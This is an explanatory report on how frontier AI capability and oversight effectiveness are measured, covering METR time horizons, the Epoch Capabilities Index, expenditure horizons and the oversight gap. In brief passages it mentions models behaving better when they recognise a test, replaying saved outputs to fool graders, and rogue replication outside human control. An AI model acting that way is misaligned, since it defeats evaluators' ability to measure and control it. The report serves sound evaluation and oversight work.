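# Real-time measurement of AI capability and oversight effectiveness

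## What is measured, for whom, and how fast it must be

Real-time measurement of AI means tracking what the most capable AI systems can do, and how well people oversee them, while both are changing. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development (R&D) are rising fast and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR had just added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Models kept improving on tasks a program can check but did worse on tasks that called for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

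AI companies decide whether to release frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and governments decide what rules should require of such models. Both rely on the latest measurements they have. If capability has changed since then, or if the test was too easy to show a model's limits, a company may release the model with the wrong safeguards, or a government may set a rule's threshold in the wrong place. Measurement lag is the time between a change and a usable measurement that shows it.

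Capability here means what a model can do when testers use prompts, tools and computing power to get its best performance, a process called elicitation. A poorly elicited model may fail tasks it could otherwise do, so its score is only a lower bound on its capability. Oversight effectiveness means how well people and their tools understand and control what AI systems do. It needs its own measurements because a gain in capability can leave oversight no better or even weaken it. For example, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

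### Benchmarks, agents and baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way. For years developers tracked AI progress with benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, law and summarising text, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), criticises benchmarks for AI research because real research has vaguer goals, lasts longer and gives messier feedback.

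Many newer benchmarks test agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. An agent asked to book a cheap flight to Lisbon, for example, opens the airline's site, tries the next day if the first date is sold out, and fills in the form. To do this, the model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. The same model can perform differently in another harness, so a score describes the model and harness together. Chan and colleagues warn that scores from different set-ups are hard to compare.

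Testers often gauge a task's difficulty with a human baseline, the measured time or success of skilled people on the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) timed people with the right expertise on software and reasoning tasks, and the time they needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is based on this relationship. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability.

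The human time assigned to a task depends on whose attempts are counted. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR averages only successful human attempts. Counting the failures raised the time horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time (how long the horizon takes to double) changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the pace of the trend looks more reliable than any single model's score.

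Benchmarks also saturate: when the best models score near the top, the scores no longer distinguish between them. METR had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. As Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains, METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it cannot, and Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. If a rule required extra safeguards at 24 hours or more, that interval would leave it unclear whether the rule applied. Testers can write a harder benchmark, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones, so the trend line ends. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes this as the normal state of the field before METR's time horizons.

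### The oversight gap

Oversight has no exam with an agreed pass mark. What it does have is a useful set of distinctions, from Chan and colleagues. Their subject is AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do parts of the research and engineering that produce new AI systems, though the same terms fit other work that people hand to AI. In their definition an actor has oversight to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors. Oversight demand is how much of this the process needs. Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff time and tools available for it. Oversight achieved is how much actually happens. The quantity they care about is the difference:

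oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The formula omits capacity because a company can own good monitoring tools and not use them, either to save money or time or out of negligence.

AI help can widen or narrow the gap, as an invented example shows. A software team makes 200 code changes a week that each need careful review. The reviewers have 110 hours a week and manage two changes an hour, so they could review 220, but in practice they review 180. The company then gives its engineers coding agents, and output triples. Later it buys a review tool that lets each reviewer handle six changes an hour.

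| Situation | Demand (changes per week) | Capacity | Achieved | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the agents | 200 | 220 | 180 | 20 |
| Agents write code, people review as before | 600 | 220 | 220 | 380 |
| Agents write code, reviewers use the new tool | 600 | 660 | 600 | 0 |
| Same tool, half the reviewing hours go to other work | 600 | 660 | 330 | 270 |

The agents widen the gap from 20 to 380, even though the reviewers now use every hour they have. The tool closes the gap, and then a staffing decision reopens most of it. Chan and colleagues mention this last possibility, that people may spend the time AI frees on advancing capabilities instead of oversight. The arithmetic also assumes that a reviewer with the tool catches as many errors per change as before. If the tool makes people skim, the zero in the third row is wrong, and only measuring the detection rate (the share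 of bad actions that a reviewer or monitor catches) would reveal the error.

The paper also describes mechanisms other than volume. People who stop writing code may lose the hands-on knowledge that lets them spot mistakes. Automated research may produce results that reviewers cannot follow, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision, so demand for oversight grows even if the number of decisions does not. On the other hand, AI systems leave logs and written reasoning that a human colleague would not, and a company can monitor an agent around the clock, which no employee would accept. More capable systems may also make fewer errors than people do, which would lower demand.

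There is little data on which effects are stronger. Demand is also hard to define, because oversight costs money and slows research, so people disagree about how much is enough. Chan and colleagues avoid this dispute by looking at changes in demand instead of its absolute level. That is sensible, but an observer may then know that the gap is widening without knowing how wide it is.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looks at oversight of AI systems more broadly. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides the work into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. All of it relies on four things an overseer can inspect:

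- the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer;
- its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task;
- its actions on the outside world;
- its messages to other AI systems.

UK AISI concludes from 25 expert interviews and a literature review that existing oversight techniques largely work for today's systems, and it identifies more than twenty ways they could degrade. These are mostly judgments about what may happen, and the experts disagreed on several of them. But the institute also describes a gap that already exists. Nobody regularly measures many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some of it could disappear without anyone noticing.

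### Four speeds of measurement

"Real-time" measurement of AI can mean anything from a log updated every second to a report published once a year. The right speed depends on the decision the measurement informs.

Continuous logs record what agents do as they do it. They inform the quickest decisions: whether to block an action, undo it or suspend the agent. Totals over several weeks show how use is changing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's daily AI use in October at $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. But logs cover only what agents did, so they don't reveal abilities that nobody called on.

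During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test each one. These tests can help it decide whether to continue training, whether to tighten security around the model's files, and whether to let staff start using the model. A test at release would come too late for these decisions. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR noted that two of the risks it studies, AI R&D automation and rogue replication (AI systems copying themselves and running outside human control), can arise before any public deployment.

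Tests on checkpoints must take little time and compute because there are many checkpoints. One candidate is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has shared the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested the series as an aid to pacing the frontier. A developer could easily compute perplexity for a checkpoint, but it doesn't show which tasks the model can now do.

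A test at each release supports the decision that gets the most attention, which is whether to publish the model, to whom and with what safeguards. Testers can do better elicitation at this stage. METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and the assessment also looked six months ahead, assuming that the trend would not break. Looking ahead helps if the next test is late, as outside tests often are. METR's public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, states that METR may not measure a model until some time after release because its capacity is limited, and that it skips some releases entirely.

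Periodic reports suit decisions about laws, reporting duties and research budgets, which change over months or years. They can combine many kinds of evidence and give experts time to argue, but AI may change substantially between issues. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025 as an annual publication. Later that year, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced a shorter interim update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They cited a study of the length of software tasks that the best systems completed half the time. That length grew from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August, so a policymaker still relying on the January figure in August would have underestimated it by a factor of about three.

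A measurement is fast enough if it arrives before the decision it is meant to inform and while its result is still accurate. That standard gets stricter as development speeds up. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when AI helps build its own successor, each shorter cycle leaves less time to verify the new model before it starts work on the next one.

### Who measures, and what they can see

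Developers see the most because they have the logs, checkpoints, computing budgets and staff. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, a result only OpenAI could have reported. But developers also choose what to publish, and Chan and colleagues expect that companies may leave out weak results or report them selectively. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to track and publish indicators of how far AI is accelerating AI development.

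Non-profit evaluators see less of each company but can compare several. The main example is METR. According to The Indian Express, it had about 30 people in the spring of 2026 and was funded mainly by private philanthropies, with free computing credits but no cash from the major AI companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR also now assesses each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, which suits risks that come from how a company uses AI internally.

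METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's data in the autumn of 2026 showed how much access matters. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw training data records, computing figures and the results of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by more than the 1.7 times given in the company's own documentation for a recent model, because METR counted unreleased models. But the access required secrecy, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like.

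Anthropic has also said that it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, which would make them embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside a developer. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such access still depends on company policy and falls far short of the independence that bank examiners have. Even honest evaluators are in a weak position to report bad news about a developer that can withdraw their access.

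People outside these arrangements depend on what the insiders publish. METR shares its analysis code and raw data, so ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong author, could recalculate its trend. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time, and had to ask METR for the data needed to check.

Governments could collect some of this missing information, since they can compel disclosure and keep what they learn confidential. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build confidential reporting systems, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, so that companies can report figures they would not share with competitors. In the United States, requirements for independent audits were still being worked out in November 2026 through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress.

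## Choosing a scale for capability

Measuring capability requires a scale on which a change of a given size means something. A benchmark score, the share of tasks that a model gets right, is fine for comparing two models on one test but poor for tracking change.

Suppose a model's ability grows by the same amount every year, and its score on one benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, as benchmark scores roughly do. The yearly scores might be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that progress sped up and then slowed down, even though it was steady. Scores also stop distinguishing between models near the bottom and top of the curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that OpenAI's first two language models, GPT and GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2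 was far more capable.

A score also depends on how much the tester spends. Testers usually fix a budget and report each model's score at that budget, according to a survey of capability metrics by METR (2026). This works if extra spending soon stops raising the score, but often the score keeps rising. For example, no single percentage captures the capability of AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs. The survey reports that its accuracy rose from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

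Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by measuring capability instead in hours of human work, points on a scale shared by many benchmarks, or dollars.

### Time horizon

METR measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps, and longer tasks have more steps. Its original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 97 were software tasks that take one minute to about 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. METR reports that skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

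METR then runs a model on the same tasks, records which ones it completes, and fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1) to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two is the same step as going from one hour to two.

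The slope, β, describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Each time the task length doubles, the natural logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) drops by β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original suite, so doubling the length divides the odds by about 1.8. If more than half of the models tested on a benchmark have slopes below 0.25, METR considers the link between human completion time and model success too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful on that benchmark.

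Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, makes a good worked example. On the original suite METR put its 50% horizon at 289 minutes, which AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, rounds to 4 hours and 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Those two numbers are enough to recover the slope:

1. At 80% success the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and ln 4 = 1.386.
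2. The ratio of the two horizons is 289 / 27 = 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings.
3. So β = 1.386 / 3.42 = 0.405.

Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by a factor of 1.5, a flatter decline than average. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon would have been 58 minutes, about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is the ratio METR found for earlier models. Opus 4.5 could do some long tasks, but it failed more short ones than a typical model with the same 50% horizon.

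The same curve gives a task length for any other success rate. At 95% the odds are 19, and ln 19 = 2.944. Dividing that by 0.405 gives 7.3, so the task length at 95% is 289 minutes halved 7.3 times.

| Success rate | Doublings below 289 minutes | Task length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 3.4 | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 7.3 | 1.9 minutes |
| 99% | 11.3 | 7 seconds |

The last two rows deserve little trust. They depend on the tail of the curve, whose shape METR assumed, and small errors in the slope have large effects there. A slope of 0.6, for example, would put the 95% horizon at almost 10 minutes instead of 2. A few broken tasks or scoring errors could also account for most of the failures at 95%, though they hardly matter at 50%. The suite also changes task type at about this length, from single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds to software tasks of one minute or more.

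Oddly, passing more short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, says that editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% sooner. Anyone who needs 95% reliability should test a model directly on many tasks of the relevant length. Twenty is too few, because a model that succeeds 95% of the time would fail one of them on average and could easily fail none or two.

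Based on the curve, Opus 4.5 has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task, so a horizon of 289 minutes does not mean that the model can be relied on for shorter tasks. It also does not mean that the model can work alone for 289 minutes.

The time horizon also leaves out cost. METR gave models enough tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for their success rates to level off, regardless of cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has tried a version that counts a success only if the model costs no more than a set fraction of what the human would, from a quarter down to one thirty-second. Redwood fits one curve to the chance of passing and another to the chance that a pass is within the cost limit, then multiplies them. The curves are separate because longer tasks are harder to pass but easier to do for less than a person's wage.

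### The case against METR's tasks and testers

*Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, argues that the time horizon shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin's first objection is that the tasks differ from real work. A program scores all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment seldom changes unless the model changes it. METR listed these differences itself and rated its tasks for "messiness". On the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

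He objects even more strongly to the human completion times. METR used 286 successful attempts on 97 software tasks, about three per task, and found its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly, although it also gave bonuses for finishing quickly and successfully. About a third of the tasks in the larger collection that METR drew on have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

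Some errors in the human task times have limited effects. If METR's testers were all too slow by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor, but the growth rate would be unchanged. A tenfold error in the horizons amounts to only 3.3 doublings. Random errors in individual task times also partly cancel when METR fits one curve to the whole suite.

In METR's own checks, models did worse on messier tasks, but their performance improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau. METR also tested models on a small set of real changes to its own code. The results were compatible with the measured horizons when task length was based on how long outside contractors took. The code's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. A "four-hour task" therefore takes four hours for someone new to the project, but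 may take an insider well under an hour.

These replies defend the trend much better than the level. They don't cover errors that grow with task length, such as hours being padded more on long tasks, which would distort the trend too. Averaging also doesn't help much where there are few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that the best models were passing through in 2025, and warns that a developer could train for their publicly known topics, even by accident. The suite also had few tasks above that range, since the tasks behind the original horizon mostly took people eight hours or less.

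Witkin's point about realism is well supported. According to Newsroom America, one of the open-ended tasks in METR's November 2026 update was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. A time horizon is good evidence of a model's capability on self-contained software tasks that a program can score, but it is a guess for other work.

### Capability index

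A capability index avoids timing people at all. It infers the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores of the models that took it. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the method behind it is the one in the paper by Ho and colleagues:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it.

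A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores alone, by finding the values that together come closest to reproducing them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 they would have had if every model had been tested on every benchmark.

The method works despite the gaps because some models have taken both old and new tests. In an invented example, two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, and the easy one has difficulty 0. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 73%, which puts its capability at 1. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its capability equals the hard test's difficulty. Model C takes both. Its 88% on the easy test puts its capability at 2, and its 27% on the hard test puts that test's difficulty one unit above its capability, at 3. Model B's capability is therefore also 3,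 two units above model A's, even though A and B never took the same test.

Real slopes differ and scores are noisy, so the method needs many such links. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results. The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place because if almost every model fails a test, its estimated difficulty is uncertain and probably too high.

The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

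The two models were 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, and that distance is now 20 points, so one point is about 0.042 units. On a benchmark as steep as WinoGrande, a one-point gain raises a score near 50% by roughly one percentage point, and a score near 0% or 100% by much less.

The ECI scale has an arbitrary zero and no maximum, so a score of 150 does not mean "50% better than 100". A one-point difference is usually too small to show that one model is more capable than another. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, a score of 162.48 with an interval from 159.33 to 165.76, so it cannot be distinguished from GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.71. A model's score can also shift when the model itself has not changed, because Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores when new results come in.

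A single number also hides what a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A specialised model can excel at its speciality and still get a low index. The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including mistakes in their answer keys and developers' efforts to score well on them.

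Points are hard to picture, so people convert them into hours. Ho and colleagues found that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. But this relationship comes from models METR had already tested and may not hold for others. It also has the same limits as METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that horizons converted from the ECI are far longer than those on OpenAI's and Google's real work.

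### Expenditure horizon

AI research involves a good deal of optimisation, such as making a training program run faster. Here a pass mark wastes information. A 2% speed-up is better than a 1% speed-up, and both cost something to find. In July 2026 METR (2026) proposed a measure for this kind of work, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human buy equal improvement. If s_A(x) is the improvement that the agent achieves with x dollars and s_H(x) is what people achieve with the same money, then

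expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

The agent is better value than people only below that budget. The measure assumes that agents start fast and then run out of ideas, as they did in earlier tests. METR compares such an agent to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches, and who clears them quickly but won't double the harvest by going round the tree again.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes.

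To draw the human line, METR estimated the labor cost of a 1% speed-up. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their records had taken about 140 hours and produced a total speed-up of 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each contribution, then multiplied its estimates by 1.58 because they were lower than the contestants' own. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

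METR then started six models from the contest's 78th record, a run of 85.56 seconds, and spent up to $10,000 on each. It re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some lucky ones. None of the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 held up in the re-runs, so both had horizons of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speed-up of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1% and a horizon of $2,300.

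These amounts are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the contest. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping. Much of the work was "fiddling with knobs", and some changes worked only because they fitted the contest's exact finishing line.

The result depends heavily on the human price, as METR's own check shows:

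| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest price, the ranking of the two models reverses. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 budget for a run. The human price could also easily be wrong. One contestant mentioned spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. METR did not count those hours, and its estimate for everyone's work on the contest since 2024 is only about 1,650 hours. METR replies that a fixed error in the human price should mostly preserve the comparison between models, and it does at the two higher prices in the table. For now, the ranking is more useful than the dollar figure.

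The starting point is also hard to choose. If METR starts from a recent record, earlier agents may already have taken the easy gains, which shortens the horizon. If it starts from an older one, the model may have seen the later records in training, and METR found such contamination when it tried this.

The trial covered only agents working alone, but many researchers work with an agent, and the pair might do much better than either alone. The measure also stops working once agents beat people at every budget, because the two curves no longer cross and the horizon has no finite value. For that case, METR lists an alternative, the ratio of what people would spend to reach a fixed result to what the agent spends. This ratio remains usable however far ahead agents get. If people need $2,500 and an agent needs $500, it is 5.

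### Are the steps on these scales equal?

Celsius is an interval scale, which means that going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, so the available measures can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If he is right, a sentence like "AI progress has doubled its pace" has no definite meaning until someone names the measure.

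The same progress can look steady on one scale and sharply accelerating on another. The Rosetta Stone paper gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so the two steps are nearly equal. The paper's formula for converting capability into time horizons turns these scores into about 4, 30 and 181 minutes, which makes the second step almost six times the first.

No scale is clearly the right one. Minutes have a true zero and equal steps, but Lewis points out that they are equal steps of human time. People's time on a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty, and if so, an exponential rise in time horizons would partly reflect how people work. On METR's later suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than the whole distance from zero to Opus 4.5. Taken literally, that would make this one update a bigger advance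 than everything in AI before it, which few people would accept.

The ECI has a different weakness. The distances it gives between models depend on Epoch AI's assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, which makes a rise from 50% to 73% equal to a rise from 73% to 88% on the same benchmark. Without that assumption, the data would determine only the order of the models. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index, because people write new ones to separate the latest models. If most of the new ones test coding, the index favours models that code well.

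Epoch AI accepts part of this. It calls the ECI linear in the sense that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but says other things people care about need not rise in line with it. The order of the models is fairly reliable, even if the distances between their scores are not. Lewis finds that replacing ECI scores with ranks changes little, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97.

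Many decisions need only a ranking of models by capability. A rule that requires extra safeguards above a certain score, for example, works the same way if someone stretches the scale, provided that the threshold moves with it. The rule also depends on evidence that models above the threshold are dangerous, and no choice of scale can provide that. The distances between scores matter when someone wants to extrapolate a trend or claim that it has sped up or slowed down.

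Lewis would rather ask narrower questions and answer each in its own units, but he considers economic measures the least bad summary. This is a good argument for the expenditure horizon, despite the faults of its first trial. A dollar saved is the same amount at any budget, and a company can decide whether to pay for an agent or a researcher without defining capability.

### Matching the scale to the question

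| Question | Suitable scale | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two models is better at one defined skill? | Benchmark score at the same budget | Uninformative near 0% and 100% |
| How long a self-contained software task can a model complete? | Time horizon, at the success rate the user needs | Depends on who the human testers were; weak above 80% success |
| Which models are stronger overall when they have taken different tests? | Capability index | A lead of a point or two is noise; hides specialities |
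| Up to what budget is an agent a better buy than a person for an optimisation problem? | Expenditure horizon | Very sensitive to the estimated price of human work |
| How much cheaper is an agent that beats people at every budget? | Human cost divided by agent cost for the same result | May differ from one target result to another |
| Is more spending on the same model worthwhile? | The full curve of score against spending | Expensive to measure; no single headline number |

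## Building tests harder than the models can pass

A test can't measure the full capability of a model that passes every task, because a model just good enough to pass gets the same score as one that is far better. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index both have this problem, because researchers calculate them from what models get right and wrong. To keep measuring capability, evaluators have to keep writing harder tasks, which gets more expensive as models improve.

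### What a failure is worth

Suppose every task in a suite takes a skilled person 16 hours, and a model's odds of success fall with task length at the average rate METR found, a slope of 0.6. The table shows which 50% time horizons fit each result. It leaves out horizons so short that the model would have less than a 5% chance of scoring that high, and horizons so long that it would have less than a 5% chance of scoring that low.

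| Tasks passed | Shortest horizon that fits | Longest horizon that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 20 hours | no limit |
| 4 of 5 | 7.5 hours | about 3,200 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 3 hours | 285 hours |
| 50 of 50 | 400 hours | no limit |
| 25 of 50 | 9 hours | 29 hours |

A single failure sets an upper limit, but 3,200 hours is more than a year and a half of full-time work. Adding tasks doesn't help if the model passes those too. To get a narrow range, a tester needs many tasks near the limit of what the model can do.

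Real suites have tasks of many lengths, so failures on shorter tasks also help place the curve. The estimate for long tasks then depends on the curve keeping its shape at lengths with little data.

Safety decisions often depend on the upper limit of what a model can do. A test that a model passes can't help a company show that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model had reached the top of the tests that Anthropic used to rule out the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher, so the company asked 16 of its own researchers whether it could, and they said no. They may well have been right, but an outsider has less reason to trust a developer's survey of its own staff than a test the model failed.

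### How long hard benchmarks last

Benchmark writers try to make tests hard enough to leave models plenty of room to improve, but scores have risen quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from experts in over 100 fields, the best systems' scores rose from about 5% at the start of 2025 to about 25% in October, as Bengio and colleagues noted at the time.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, stayed difficult for models for little more than a year. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model. It also reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve completely. The best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released that test in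 March 2026.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | What changed in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5%, start of 2025 | about 25%, October 2025 | No change reported |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 98%, September 2026 | Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | None; this is the foundation's like-for-like figure |
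| ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness | no early score | 99.9%, September 2026 | The harness used context-management features designed by OpenAI |

The changes matter more for ARC-AGI-3 than for FrontierMath, where corrections to the problems can't explain a rise from 5% to 98%. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness determines whether models have saturated the test or still have more than a third of its range left. Models reached even the lower score within six months of release, so a team that spends six months building a benchmark may publish it when models have already covered half its range.

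### From an idea to a finished suite

Building a test suite starts with choosing a domain, and that choice limits every later conclusion. METR tests software and machine-learning work because it wants to know whether AI can speed up AI research.

Next, someone writes the tasks. One might read, "This program feeds data to a training run and is too slow. Make it at least three times as fast without changing its output." The writer has to supply the program, sample data, a computer to run it on, and instructions clear enough that a failure means the model couldn't do the job.

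The scoring program for this task would time the new version and compare its output with the original's. It must also catch a model that saves the right output in advance and replays it, and it must accept good solutions the task's writer never thought of. Both requirements are harder to meet on longer tasks, where there are more ways to reach the goal. Task writers therefore prefer tasks with easily checked results, and Naam argues that this biases benchmarks towards well-defined work, even within computer science.

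Skilled people then attempt the tasks, which shows how long each one takes and whether anyone can do it. Finally, the builders look for flaws, such as by reading failed attempts to see whether the model or the task was at fault. An impossible task is especially dangerous at the top of a suite because it looks exactly like a very hard one. In the first table, one broken task among five would turn "no limit" into a meaningless limit of 3,200 hours.

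For short tasks, writing and checking take the most time. Someone may spend a day writing a ten-minute task that two people can finish in twenty minutes of combined work. For tasks that last days, the human attempts take the most time. "Port this program to another language" is a one-line instruction whatever the program's size, but a large program takes a person far longer to port.

Long tasks also aren't always hard for AI. A METR staff member's post from March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, points to agents that had built a web browser and a C compiler, imperfectly but better than most people expected. That work would take a person weeks or months, far beyond the agents' measured time horizons. But the tasks were very well specified. An agent can check whether its compiler translates test programs correctly, so it can find its own mistakes and keep going. Someone building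 a test suite that agents will fail therefore can't simply choose bigger projects of this kind.

### What it costs to time people

METR's original method shows why measured times are lacking for the longest tasks. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a summary on the personal blog emptysqua.re, testers failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which suits a scale based on doublings. If two testers succeed in two and eight hours, the task length is four hours.

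If a task takes everyone twelve hours, nobody can finish it within an eight-hour limit, so it has no successful time to record. The limit also makes the recorded length of tasks near eight hours too short. If four people would need 5, 7, 10 and 14 hours for a task, the geometric mean of their times is 8.4 hours. Only the first two would finish within the limit, so the recorded length would be 5.9 hours, the geometric mean of 5 and 7.

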